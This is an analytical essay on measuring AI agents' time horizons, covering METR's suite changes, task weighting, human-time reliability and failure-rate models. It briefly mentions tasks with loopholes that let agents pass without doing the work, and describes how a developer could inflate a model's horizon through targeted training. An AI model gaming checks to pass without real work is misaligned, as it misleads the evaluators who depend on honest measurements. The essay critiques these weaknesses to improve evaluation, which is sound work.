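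The measure stops working when agents remain cheaper than people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. This may already be happening on some research problems. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human attempts on average, at about a thirtieth of the typical cost of a human attempt. For such agents, METR suggests reporting the cost of a further 1% improvement, as it did for people.

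## Choosing the task families

After choosing a unit, an evaluator still has to choose which tasks to measure, and that choice can change the trend more than errors in the human times do. ErnestScribbler varied METR's human times in several ways and always got a doubling time within 10% of the original, but every variation used METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR adopted a suite in which about a third of the tasks were new, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%. METR considers task selection the main source of uncertainty in its horizons, ahead of any choice in the statistical analysis.

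### METR's change of suite in January 2026

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The additions were HCAST tasks that had not been part of the original paper and had since passed METR's quality checks. Most of the tasks that METR removed or revised had confusing descriptions, errors in their scoring, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR then measured 14 models again. These are some of their 50% horizons:

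| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | +0.1 |

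METR fits its trend line to the logarithm of the horizon, so the last column determines how the line moves. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's, or 4.7 doublings. On the new suite, it was 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings. The two models came out 877 days apart, so the doubling time between them falls from 188 days to 148. The models are the same, but the new suite lowers the left end of the line and raises the right end, which makes it steeper.

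For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. A forecaster who expects a milestone after five more doublings would bring its date forward by nearly six months. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

METR also switched to different software for running the agents, but it tested that change separately. With the old software on both suites, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, while o3's rose from 94 minutes to 116. Apart from random variation between runs, the change of tasks alone nearly doubled the ratio between the two models' horizons.

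The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it kept their old horizons. The GPT-4 models also lie nearer the middle of this longer series, where moving a point has little effect on the slope of the line.

The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211. But that interval allows for drawing an entirely different set of tasks, whereas the two suites share 155 tasks, some of them revised. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. An evaluator planning to enlarge a suite should write such a rule before collecting any tasks. Running several old and new models on both versions, as METR did, also helps readers see how much of a new trend comes from the tasks.

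### The same unit in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to existing benchmarks in other domains, using whatever human data were available. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes partly to models' poor perception. Physical work can be as hard for models. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on METR's software suite. Across all economically valuable tasks, METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude.

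Averaging over such different domains gives a number that doesn't match the agent's horizon in any of them. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours in software and two minutes in computer use, with a slope of 0.8 in both. If each domain supplies half the tasks at every length, the agent's overall success rate reaches 50% at about 15 minutes. If software supplies three quarters of them, it reaches 50% at about 57 minutes. Changing the mix raises the measured horizon by almost two doublings without any change in the agent.

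Questions about videos caused a different problem in METR's comparison, because the length of the video hardly affected whether models answered correctly. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only ten seconds of it. But a horizon only makes sense if success falls as tasks get longer. If the slope is only 0.1, the logistic formula gives a model that correctly answers 55% of questions about ten-minute videos a horizon of 74 minutes, and one that correctly answers 60% a horizon of 9.6 hours. For tasks like these, an evaluator should report the success rate and leave out the horizon.

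Growth rates seem to vary less than horizons do. METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains, but doubling times can still differ enough to matter for forecasts, as they did between SWE-bench Verified and METR's own tasks.

Recent acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) because a program can easily check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on working without tools, but also warns that there were too few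 earlier results to detect a change reliably.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026 used TH2, the longer and more open-ended suite mentioned earlier. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The doubling time reported in November, about 3.6 months or 110 days, is between the January suite's figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. An evaluator can't tell from these figures whether progress sped up or slowed down, because the tasks are different and the periods may be too. To find out, the evaluator would have to compare the same models over the same dates on both suites.

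METR also gave models work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a research direction is also hard to score, since nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. This makes it harder to train models on such work by rewarding success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, called these more creative tests a welcome change and was not surprised that models fell short.

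These results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a time horizon of a working week could replace a researcher for a week. But they can't yet show a trend. If every model fails, the evaluator knows only that the success rate is low, and even ten failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Giving the proposals partial credit would show progress earlier. For example, the researchers could record whether a proposed evaluation was original, whether it was feasible, and how many hours of work it would need before METR could use it.

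### How much each family and each public task counts

Similar tasks are easy to produce, so some families become much larger than others. METR's families range from one task to 20. Its square-root weights reduce the influence of large families, but an evaluator could instead weight every task or every family equally.

Suppose a suite has 20 data-conversion tasks and ten unrelated tasks, and each takes people two hours. The agent solves 18 of the conversion tasks and three of the others. With a slope of 0.8, the three weightings give very different horizons:

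| Weighting | Weighted success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 70% | 5.8 hours |
| Square-root weights | 49% | 1.9 hours |
| Every family counts equally | 35% | 57 minutes |

This example is deliberately extreme, and the effect on METR's real suite should be much smaller. None of the three weightings is correct for every purpose. If data conversion makes up two thirds of the work an employer wants done, the first row applies. Square-root weights are a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how common each kind of work is, but the evaluator should check how much the result changes under the other two weightings.

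Weighting also affects the comparison between public and private tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. The public tasks are one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks seem to belong to separate families, so each has full weight, and together they count slightly more than a single family of 20 tasks. All five are eight hours long, so success on them strongly affects the long end of the curve.

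METR compared Opus 4.6's results on these tasks with those of its predecessor:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Build a program that uses a model to solve coding contests | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |

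A reader might suspect from such a jump that the model had seen the solutions, but the comparison can't show whether it had, because removing the public tasks also removes every RE-Bench task, and with them most of the long optimisation problems that Opus 4.6 seems to be good at. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of publication needs to pair each public task with a private one that closely resembles it in subject and length. If the model does much better on the public tasks, memorisation is a likely explanation.

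### Thin ranges and gaming

A suite of more than 200 tasks may have very few near a particular model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The fitted curve gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although the model solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours. It solved none of those between two and four hours.

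Only six tasks took between two and four hours, and most came from hacking contests. Even if the model failed all six, its true success rate on such tasks could have been as high as 39%. According to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking because the skill is dangerous. If so, a precaution specific to hacking lowered a number that people read as a measure of general ability.

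The same weakness would make it easy for a developer to raise the horizon on purpose. METR had published a short description of each HCAST task, so a developer could see that the tasks in this range were mostly about hacking and machine learning, then buy or generate training problems on those subjects without needing the tasks themselves. A developer could also raise the horizon unintentionally, because both subjects are commercially valuable and developers train on them anyway.

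A few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially, as a rough calculation shows. According to a comment on the post, GPT-5 scored about 70% on METR's suite and Opus 4.5 about 75%. On 170 tasks, that difference is eight or nine tasks, and Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. Each additional task therefore lengthened the horizon by about 9%, ignoring the weights. A developer that gained four tasks through targeted training would lengthen its model's horizon by roughly 40%, which would look like two months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

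The post also argues that the smooth trend adds little to plain accuracy. Its writer calculated horizons from each model's overall score alone, with a fixed slope of 0.7, and got much the same exponential trend. This shows that the overall score contains most of the information, but it doesn't make the trend meaningless, because the horizons still depend on measured human times and the trend would have flattened if scores had stopped rising. Another commenter estimated horizons from only the tasks near each length, without assuming a logistic curve, and found a similar trend with wider confidence intervals.

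One of the time-horizon paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks is one of the main reasons people overrate the measure. An evaluator can at least report the number of tasks and families in each range of lengths beside the horizon. Recomputing the horizon with one family left out at a time would show whether a new record depends on a single subject. Keeping the subjects of some tasks secret, as well as their solutions, would make targeted training harder.

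### Tidy tasks and automatic scoring

Most benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. METR notes that its own tasks are well defined and self-contained. None involves a conversation with a person, although most human projects that last months require people to work together. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would describe an AI that does a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or one that does it with no feedback.

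Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or an unclear goal. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This supports using the suite to estimate a trend more than to predict what an agent can do in an office. METR could package and score even the messiest tasks in the suite, so the result may not extend to work that nobody can package.

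Benchmark builders also select tasks with future models in mind. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. This is a sensible way to spend money, since a task that no model solves for ten years provides no measurements in the meantime, but it can overstate a model's horizon. Suppose half of all eight-hour jobs look hopeless for AI and the builder leaves them out. A model that later solves 60% of the remaining jobs and almost none of the excluded ones would solve about 30% of all eight-hour jobs. Its horizon would be more than eight hours on the suite but much shorter on a random sample of jobs.

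Automatic scoring favours models in two ways. First, developers can train on anything a program can grade. METR notes that a gradable benchmark can avoid overstating real performance only if its tasks are more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is difficult to achieve. Second, the scoring program checks only part of what an employer wants. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

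If a fixed share of the passing solutions is unacceptable at every length, the success curve has a ceiling *c* below 100%:

success = *c* · σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Setting this equal to a success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h* · ((*c* − *p*)/*p*)^(1/β).

For a model with *h* = 10 hours and β = 0.8, the ceiling has these effects:

| Ceiling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
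| 100% | 10 hours | 106 minutes |
| 95% | 8.8 hours | 74 minutes |
| 90% | 7.6 hours | 45 minutes |
| 85% | 6.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 80% | 5.3 hours | none |

With a ceiling of 50%, as the SWE-bench result suggests, there would be no 50% horizon either, because the agent would never reach that success rate, however short the task. Acceptance by maintainers is a harsh standard, since they also send back work by people. A fair comparison would count how many human and AI solutions maintainers accept when they don't know which is which.

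Grading whole pieces of work can also distinguish models that score about the same on a benchmark index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra's grades averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable's. The graders found that models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, which an automatic test of the final answer might not detect.

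### Success rates inside AI companies

Work that employees give to agents avoids some of these selection problems, since nobody designed it as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports success rates for agents working with the company's researchers. In October, the agents completed about 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model for its users).

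Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the data from OpenAI, and similar data from Google, with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. Naam converted each company's models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into expected horizons in hours. The expected 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the expected horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

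Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The explanation offered is that real work is messier than benchmarks, which tend to use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam credits METR with recognising this gap and trying to close it.

The size of the gap depends on the success rate. If OpenAI's 46% applies to tasks of about 2.8 hours, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, a slope of 0.8 gives a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. The converted 80% horizon for OpenAI's models is about 6.6 hours, and the same slope gives a 50% horizon of about 37 hours. The gap at 50% is then 16-fold, half as large as at 80%, though the conversion is uncertain for horizons this long.

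One objection that Naam answers is that some of the tasks may be impossible. METR tries to make sure its tasks are possible, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be. Impossible tasks limit the maximum success rate, which shortens the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.8, OpenAI's 33-fold gap would disappear if 19% of the tasks were impossible.

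However, OpenAI's other figure is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If 19% of tasks of every length were impossible and the converted horizon were otherwise right, agents would succeed at about 72% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but they succeeded at 46%. Impossible tasks could explain the gap only if they were much more common among longer requests, which is plausible. OpenAI could check this by having researchers attempt a random sample of the failed tasks and counting how many they could finish.

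The human times may matter as much, because OpenAI's task lengths are estimates and may reflect how long its own researchers would take. If newcomers to the code needed 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's contractor experiment, OpenAI's 80% horizon would rise from 12 minutes to between 1 and 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to a factor of between two and seven. If the estimates already reflect a newcomer's time, this difference can't explain the gap.

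Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change as agents improve. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) says that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. It also says the company's system could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could succeed on a few carefully specified tasks of that length and still fail often on ordinary requests of two to four hours.

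A changing mix of tasks can hide progress. Suppose 80% of requests are checks on training runs and 20% are inference coding, with success rates of 79% and 25%. The overall success rate is 68%. If researchers come to trust the agents and make inference coding 60% of their requests, the overall rate falls to 47%, even though the agents are no worse. Sorting tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because the mix can change within each length band too. A company could separate changes in the agents' ability from changes in the mix by saving a random sample of requests, with the files as they were at the time, and running every new model on that sample.

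## Testing whether the unit tracks difficulty for AI

Once every task has a value, the evaluator can compare the values with agents' results. A good unit predicts success on kinds of task that weren't used to fit the curve, and a step of a given size represents the same gain in ability anywhere on its scale. Human time predicts success well on METR's software suite, but the same step can represent different gains in ability at different points on the scale.

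Nguyen and Fithian give five questions for anyone who expresses AI ability in an outside unit:

1. Do the tasks represent real work, so that solving them shows the ability the evaluator cares about?
2. Do one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability describe the results well, or would more numbers fit much better?
3. Does the unit have the same objective meaning for every task, does that meaning capture what the evaluator wants, and did someone measure it well?
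4. Does the unit predict how difficult the tasks are for AI?
5. Is the relation between the unit and difficulty the same all along the scale?

They call the fourth property *predictiveness* and the fifth *comparability*. They test only these two and assume favourable answers to the other questions, so a suite of unrepresentative tasks with badly measured times could still pass their tests.

### Predicting success on new families

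A curve nearly always looks good on the tasks used to fit it. Leaving out single tasks is an inadequate test because near copies from the same family may remain in the data used for fitting. Nguyen and Fithian therefore divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once.

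One of their measures of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and result. If the curve gives an agent a 70% chance and it succeeds, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If it fails, the penalty is 0.7², or 0.49.

Another measure tests the horizon itself. For an 80% horizon, the evaluator adds a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − *p*) when the task is shorter than the horizon and 0.2*p* when it is longer. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8, so the expected total is lowest when the horizon is set at the length where the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

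The starting point was METR's logistic curve with one slope for all AIs, in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log-odds of success = α − β · *f*(log₂ *t*),

where α is the AI's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. All 26 AIs share the same *f*, which can never fall as time increases. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI.

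Their second model adds item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty, equal to *f*(log₂ *t*) plus one random amount for its family and another for the task itself. The model also allows an AI's repeated runs on a task to agree more often than independent runs would. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on the fitted curve.

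Both new models predicted the left-out families better than the straight line did on all 12 combinations of score and weighting. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the three curves nearly coincide, so the refit gives little reason to change their horizons.

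### Where equal ratios are unequal gains

The shared spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which is why, as mentioned earlier, going from 3 to 30 minutes is a smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI needs an ability of 1.0 to have an even chance on three-minute tasks, 1.2 on 30-minute tasks and 3.0 on five-hour tasks. Take three AIs with exactly these abilities and a β of 1:

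| | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a 3-minute horizon | 50% | 45% | 12% |
| AI with a 30-minute horizon | 55% | 50% | 14% |
| AI with a 5-hour horizon | 88% | 86% | 50% |

On each of these tasks, the success rate of the AI with a 30-minute horizon is at most five percentage points higher than that of the AI with a three-minute horizon. The next tenfold increase in horizon raises the success rate by more than 30 points on every task. A chart of horizons on a logarithmic scale would show the two improvements as equally large.

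The flat region may be partly because METR's contractors spent time reading instructions on short tasks, which lengthened the recorded times without necessarily making the work harder for an AI.

An evaluator can look for such regions in another suite by estimating each task's difficulty from the AIs' results, plotting it against the logarithm of human time, and drawing a smooth curve through the points. Nguyen and Fithian compare the slope of their curve with that of a line on which human time would explain half the variation in difficulty. Where the curve is flatter than this line, human time predicts difficulty poorly.

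They also recommend plotting the predicted success rate at fixed human times, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, against the AIs' release dates. If the lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost touch, as they do in the refit, a horizon that grows from 4 to 15 minutes represents little progress. This chart is harder to summarise in a headline than a doubling time, but it shows how much better newer AIs are at each task length.

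None of this can test the scale above 30 hours, where METR's older suite has no tasks. The relation between time and difficulty could flatten again there or become much steeper. An evaluator who adds week-long tasks should therefore redraw the plot before assuming that going from one week to two is as large a gain as going from 15 hours to 30.

The flat region hardly affects METR's chart as a record of ability. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their second model to match METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. Their corrected horizons were visibly further from METR's. In the straight-line model, the logarithm of the horizon is ability divided by the slope. Ability is estimated from every task, from seconds to hours, so a flat stretch in the middle has little influence on it. Getting a correct time requires converting ability into minutes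 with the curved *f*, which METR's formula does not do. METR's chart is therefore a good plot of ability on its suite, but its time labels between 2 and 30 minutes are somewhat misleading.

### A typical task and a random one

Two tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. An "80% horizon" can therefore mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of *typical* difficulty for that length, or the length at which it completes 80% of *randomly drawn* tasks of that length.

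A hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 2 on tasks of typical difficulty. At every length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are as easy as typical tasks one-twentieth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks 20 times as long.

| Human time | Typical tasks | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50% |
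| 1 hour | 80% | 99.9% | 1% | 60% |
| 7.3 minutes | 99.6% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

At two hours, successes on easy tasks make up for failures on hard ones. On shorter tasks they no longer do, because the success rate on easy tasks can't rise above 100%. The 80% horizon is an hour for typical tasks but only about seven minutes for random ones.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found a gap of this size in METR's data. The reanalysis used an item-response model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The two definitions gave the same 50% horizons, but 80% horizons were about a tenth as long for random tasks as for typical ones. The difference was even larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR had published an estimate of about 15 minutes.

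Moss initially argued that METR was reporting the typical-task horizon and so overstated reliability about tenfold. Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry, who work on METR's horizons, replied in the comments that their curve is closer to the random-task version. METR fits the curve to all the tasks at each length, so the unusually hard ones already make it flatter and shorten the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical-task horizon but doubted that it was quite the random-task one either.

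Barry also suggested that Moss's random-task horizons were so short because Moss's model treats errors in researchers' estimates of task times as real differences in difficulty. Barry's model, which calculated horizons only from tasks with measured times, gave recent AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The tenfold reduction is therefore probably too large for tasks whose length someone has measured. It may be more accurate for a manager who guesses how long a job would take and then hands it to an agent, because errors in the guess also make it harder to predict whether the agent will succeed.

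The random-task horizon matters for most users because they can't tell in advance which jobs are unusually hard for AI. An evaluator can check a published 80% horizon without a new statistical model by counting successes on tasks between half and twice that length. If the agent succeeds on only 60% of them, the published horizon is too long, even if the curve fits well at other lengths.

The choice of definition also changes forecasts. Assuming exponential growth, Moss predicted that the 80% horizon would reach one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for random ones. If growth accelerates, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029. METR's data fit both kinds of growth about equally well, so we can't use them to tell which growth assumption is right.

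### Human time across the wider economy

On METR's suite, human time is a good predictor of difficulty outside the flat region. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a much weaker relation across ordinary office and professional work. They started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time taken by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed.

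The final data cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, answered by 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation gave 60,845 ratings on a scale of 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The same people estimated how long each task would take a person, nearly always after seeing the answers.

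The models' answers reached this standard 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues put the corresponding drop in METR's data at 1.08, which would reduce the same 60% rate to 34%.

The relation also varied by occupation. In 11 of 22 job families, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero. Some of these families had few ratings (farming had 175), so little can be concluded about them. But healthcare practitioners had 5,235 ratings and a slope of only 0.06. The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, still far below METR's, so a difference between software and other subjects cannot explain most of the gap.

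Errors in the estimated times would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The error METR found in its researchers' estimates implies a median of only about a factor of two. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely reduced the difference, since the slope only fell to 0.99.

The format of the tasks is a more likely explanation. The models received a short, self-contained description and had to answer in at most 700 words. They could not open files or run programs, and nobody tested whether the answer worked in practice. A person might need a week to prepare a safety plan because of meetings, site visits and missing records, but in the example the model is given the facts and only has to write the text. METR's agents have to do the whole job, and one uncorrected mistake can make it fail.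 The study is strong evidence against using human time to predict the quality of short written answers, but weaker evidence about agents that carry out long projects.

It also shows how misleading a doubling time can be when the success curve is flat. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. Dividing this by the slope gives the change in horizon at a fixed success rate:

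10^(0.44/0.27) ≈ 43.

A 43-fold increase in 15 months is one doubling every 2.8 months, close to the 2.7 months that Mertens and colleagues report. With a slope of 1.08, the same ten-point improvement would have lengthened the horizon only 2.6-fold, or one doubling every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report changes in the success rate. METR's test on questions about videos, described earlier, had the same problem.

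### What a success curve says about failure within a task

When success does fall with human time, it is tempting to explain the curve by what happens during a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This would make sense if a task were a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. The chance of success is then

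2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Just as half of a radioactive sample decays in each half-life, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks.

Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis with one more parameter, *k*:

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original curve. A *k* below 1 would mean that the chance of failing per minute falls as the task goes on, and a *k* above 1 that it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a two-hour horizon, these values give very different predictions:

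| Human time | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 (AI) | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result in February 2026 and concluded that agents probably have no half-life. But METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its 99% horizons are 20 times as long. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve as more plausible before considering the data, but called horizons at such high success rates deeply uncertain.

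In November 2026, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that neither curve can reveal whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The curve compares different tasks, and differences between them can produce the same shape. Suppose half the tasks at every length have a half-life of 30 minutes for an agent and the other half have one of eight hours. The agent's chance of failing per hour is constant within each task, yet its overall success rate falls more and more slowly:

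| Human time | Tasks with a 30-minute half-life | Tasks with an 8-hour half-life | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The failure rate calculated from the last column alone drops from 42% in the first hour to about 8% per hour between the fourth and the eighth, but only because the agent has failed nearly all the harder tasks by then.

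Zhao proved that when METR's slope β is 1 or less, a mixture of constant failure rates can reproduce the logistic curve exactly. A mixture of rates that rise during each task can also reproduce it exactly. β is 1 or less if the curve's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for most of METR's models.

Repeated runs can also test whether the failure rate within a task is constant. If it is, succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate rises as the task goes on, the second hour of a longer task is riskier than the first, so two successes at one hour should be as likely as one success on a task shorter than two hours. If failure times follow a Weibull distribution with shape parameter *k*, the matching length is 2^(1/*k*) hours.

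In METR's more recent public data, the median model's matching length was about 1.6 hours, which points to a rising failure rate. None of Zhao's main analyses gave a confidence interval that showed a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older data, comparing runs from different batches gave intervals that all pointed to a rising rate. The newer data were less clear. When Zhao used only the tasks with measured human times, the intervals for the ten strongest models were all compatible with a constant rate.

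These results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. Runs of the same task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must be the same at every length, and a longer task must behave like a shorter one that continues. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for an AI as one-hour tasks, the data will look the same as if agents became more error-prone during a run. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would have to stop the same task at several points and run each version repeatedly. Until someone does this, a supervisor can use a horizon curve to predict success on whole tasks, but not to judge whether an agent that has worked well for an hour has become safer to leave alone.

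### Lewis's objection to every scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that even if human time predicted AI success perfectly, we could not use it to measure how much more capable one AI is than another. That would require an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal differences in ability, and Lewis thinks no existing measure provides one. Someone who gets six questions right in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Item response theory can turn the answers into equal steps in the odds of answering correctly, but those steps measure skill at answering the questions. Equal steps in that skill may not be equal steps in the ability we care about.

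Lewis uses two Claude models to argue that ability is not proportional to time horizon. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which would be odd. On the 80% horizon, the gain is only 40% as large as all the progress before it, but the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is larger than all earlier progress on both horizons.

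Taking logarithms avoids this absurdity, and Lewis has an explanation for why it should. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer questions often use a model in which

time = 10^(difficulty − ability).

Each equal step in difficulty then multiplies the time a person needs by the same factor. If an AI advances by equal steps in difficulty, its horizon will grow exponentially because of how people slow down on harder tasks, even though the AI's own progress is linear.

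Even equal steps in the logarithm of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Lewis suggests that part of the acceleration in 2024 came from the transition between METR's single-step tasks and its longer ones. If a long task requires 20 steps in a row, an AI that improves from 95% to 97% on single steps will go from completing 36% of such tasks to completing 54%. Steady progress could then seem to speed up once the best models had mastered the short tasks and the long ones began to determine their scores. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would look similar.

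One reply is that human time is meaningful in itself. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* shares Lewis's doubts about most benchmark scores, but it counts METR's horizons among the "natural" metrics that estimate something in the real world. METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Eight hours of a contractor's labour is twice as much as four, regardless of any theory of intelligence.

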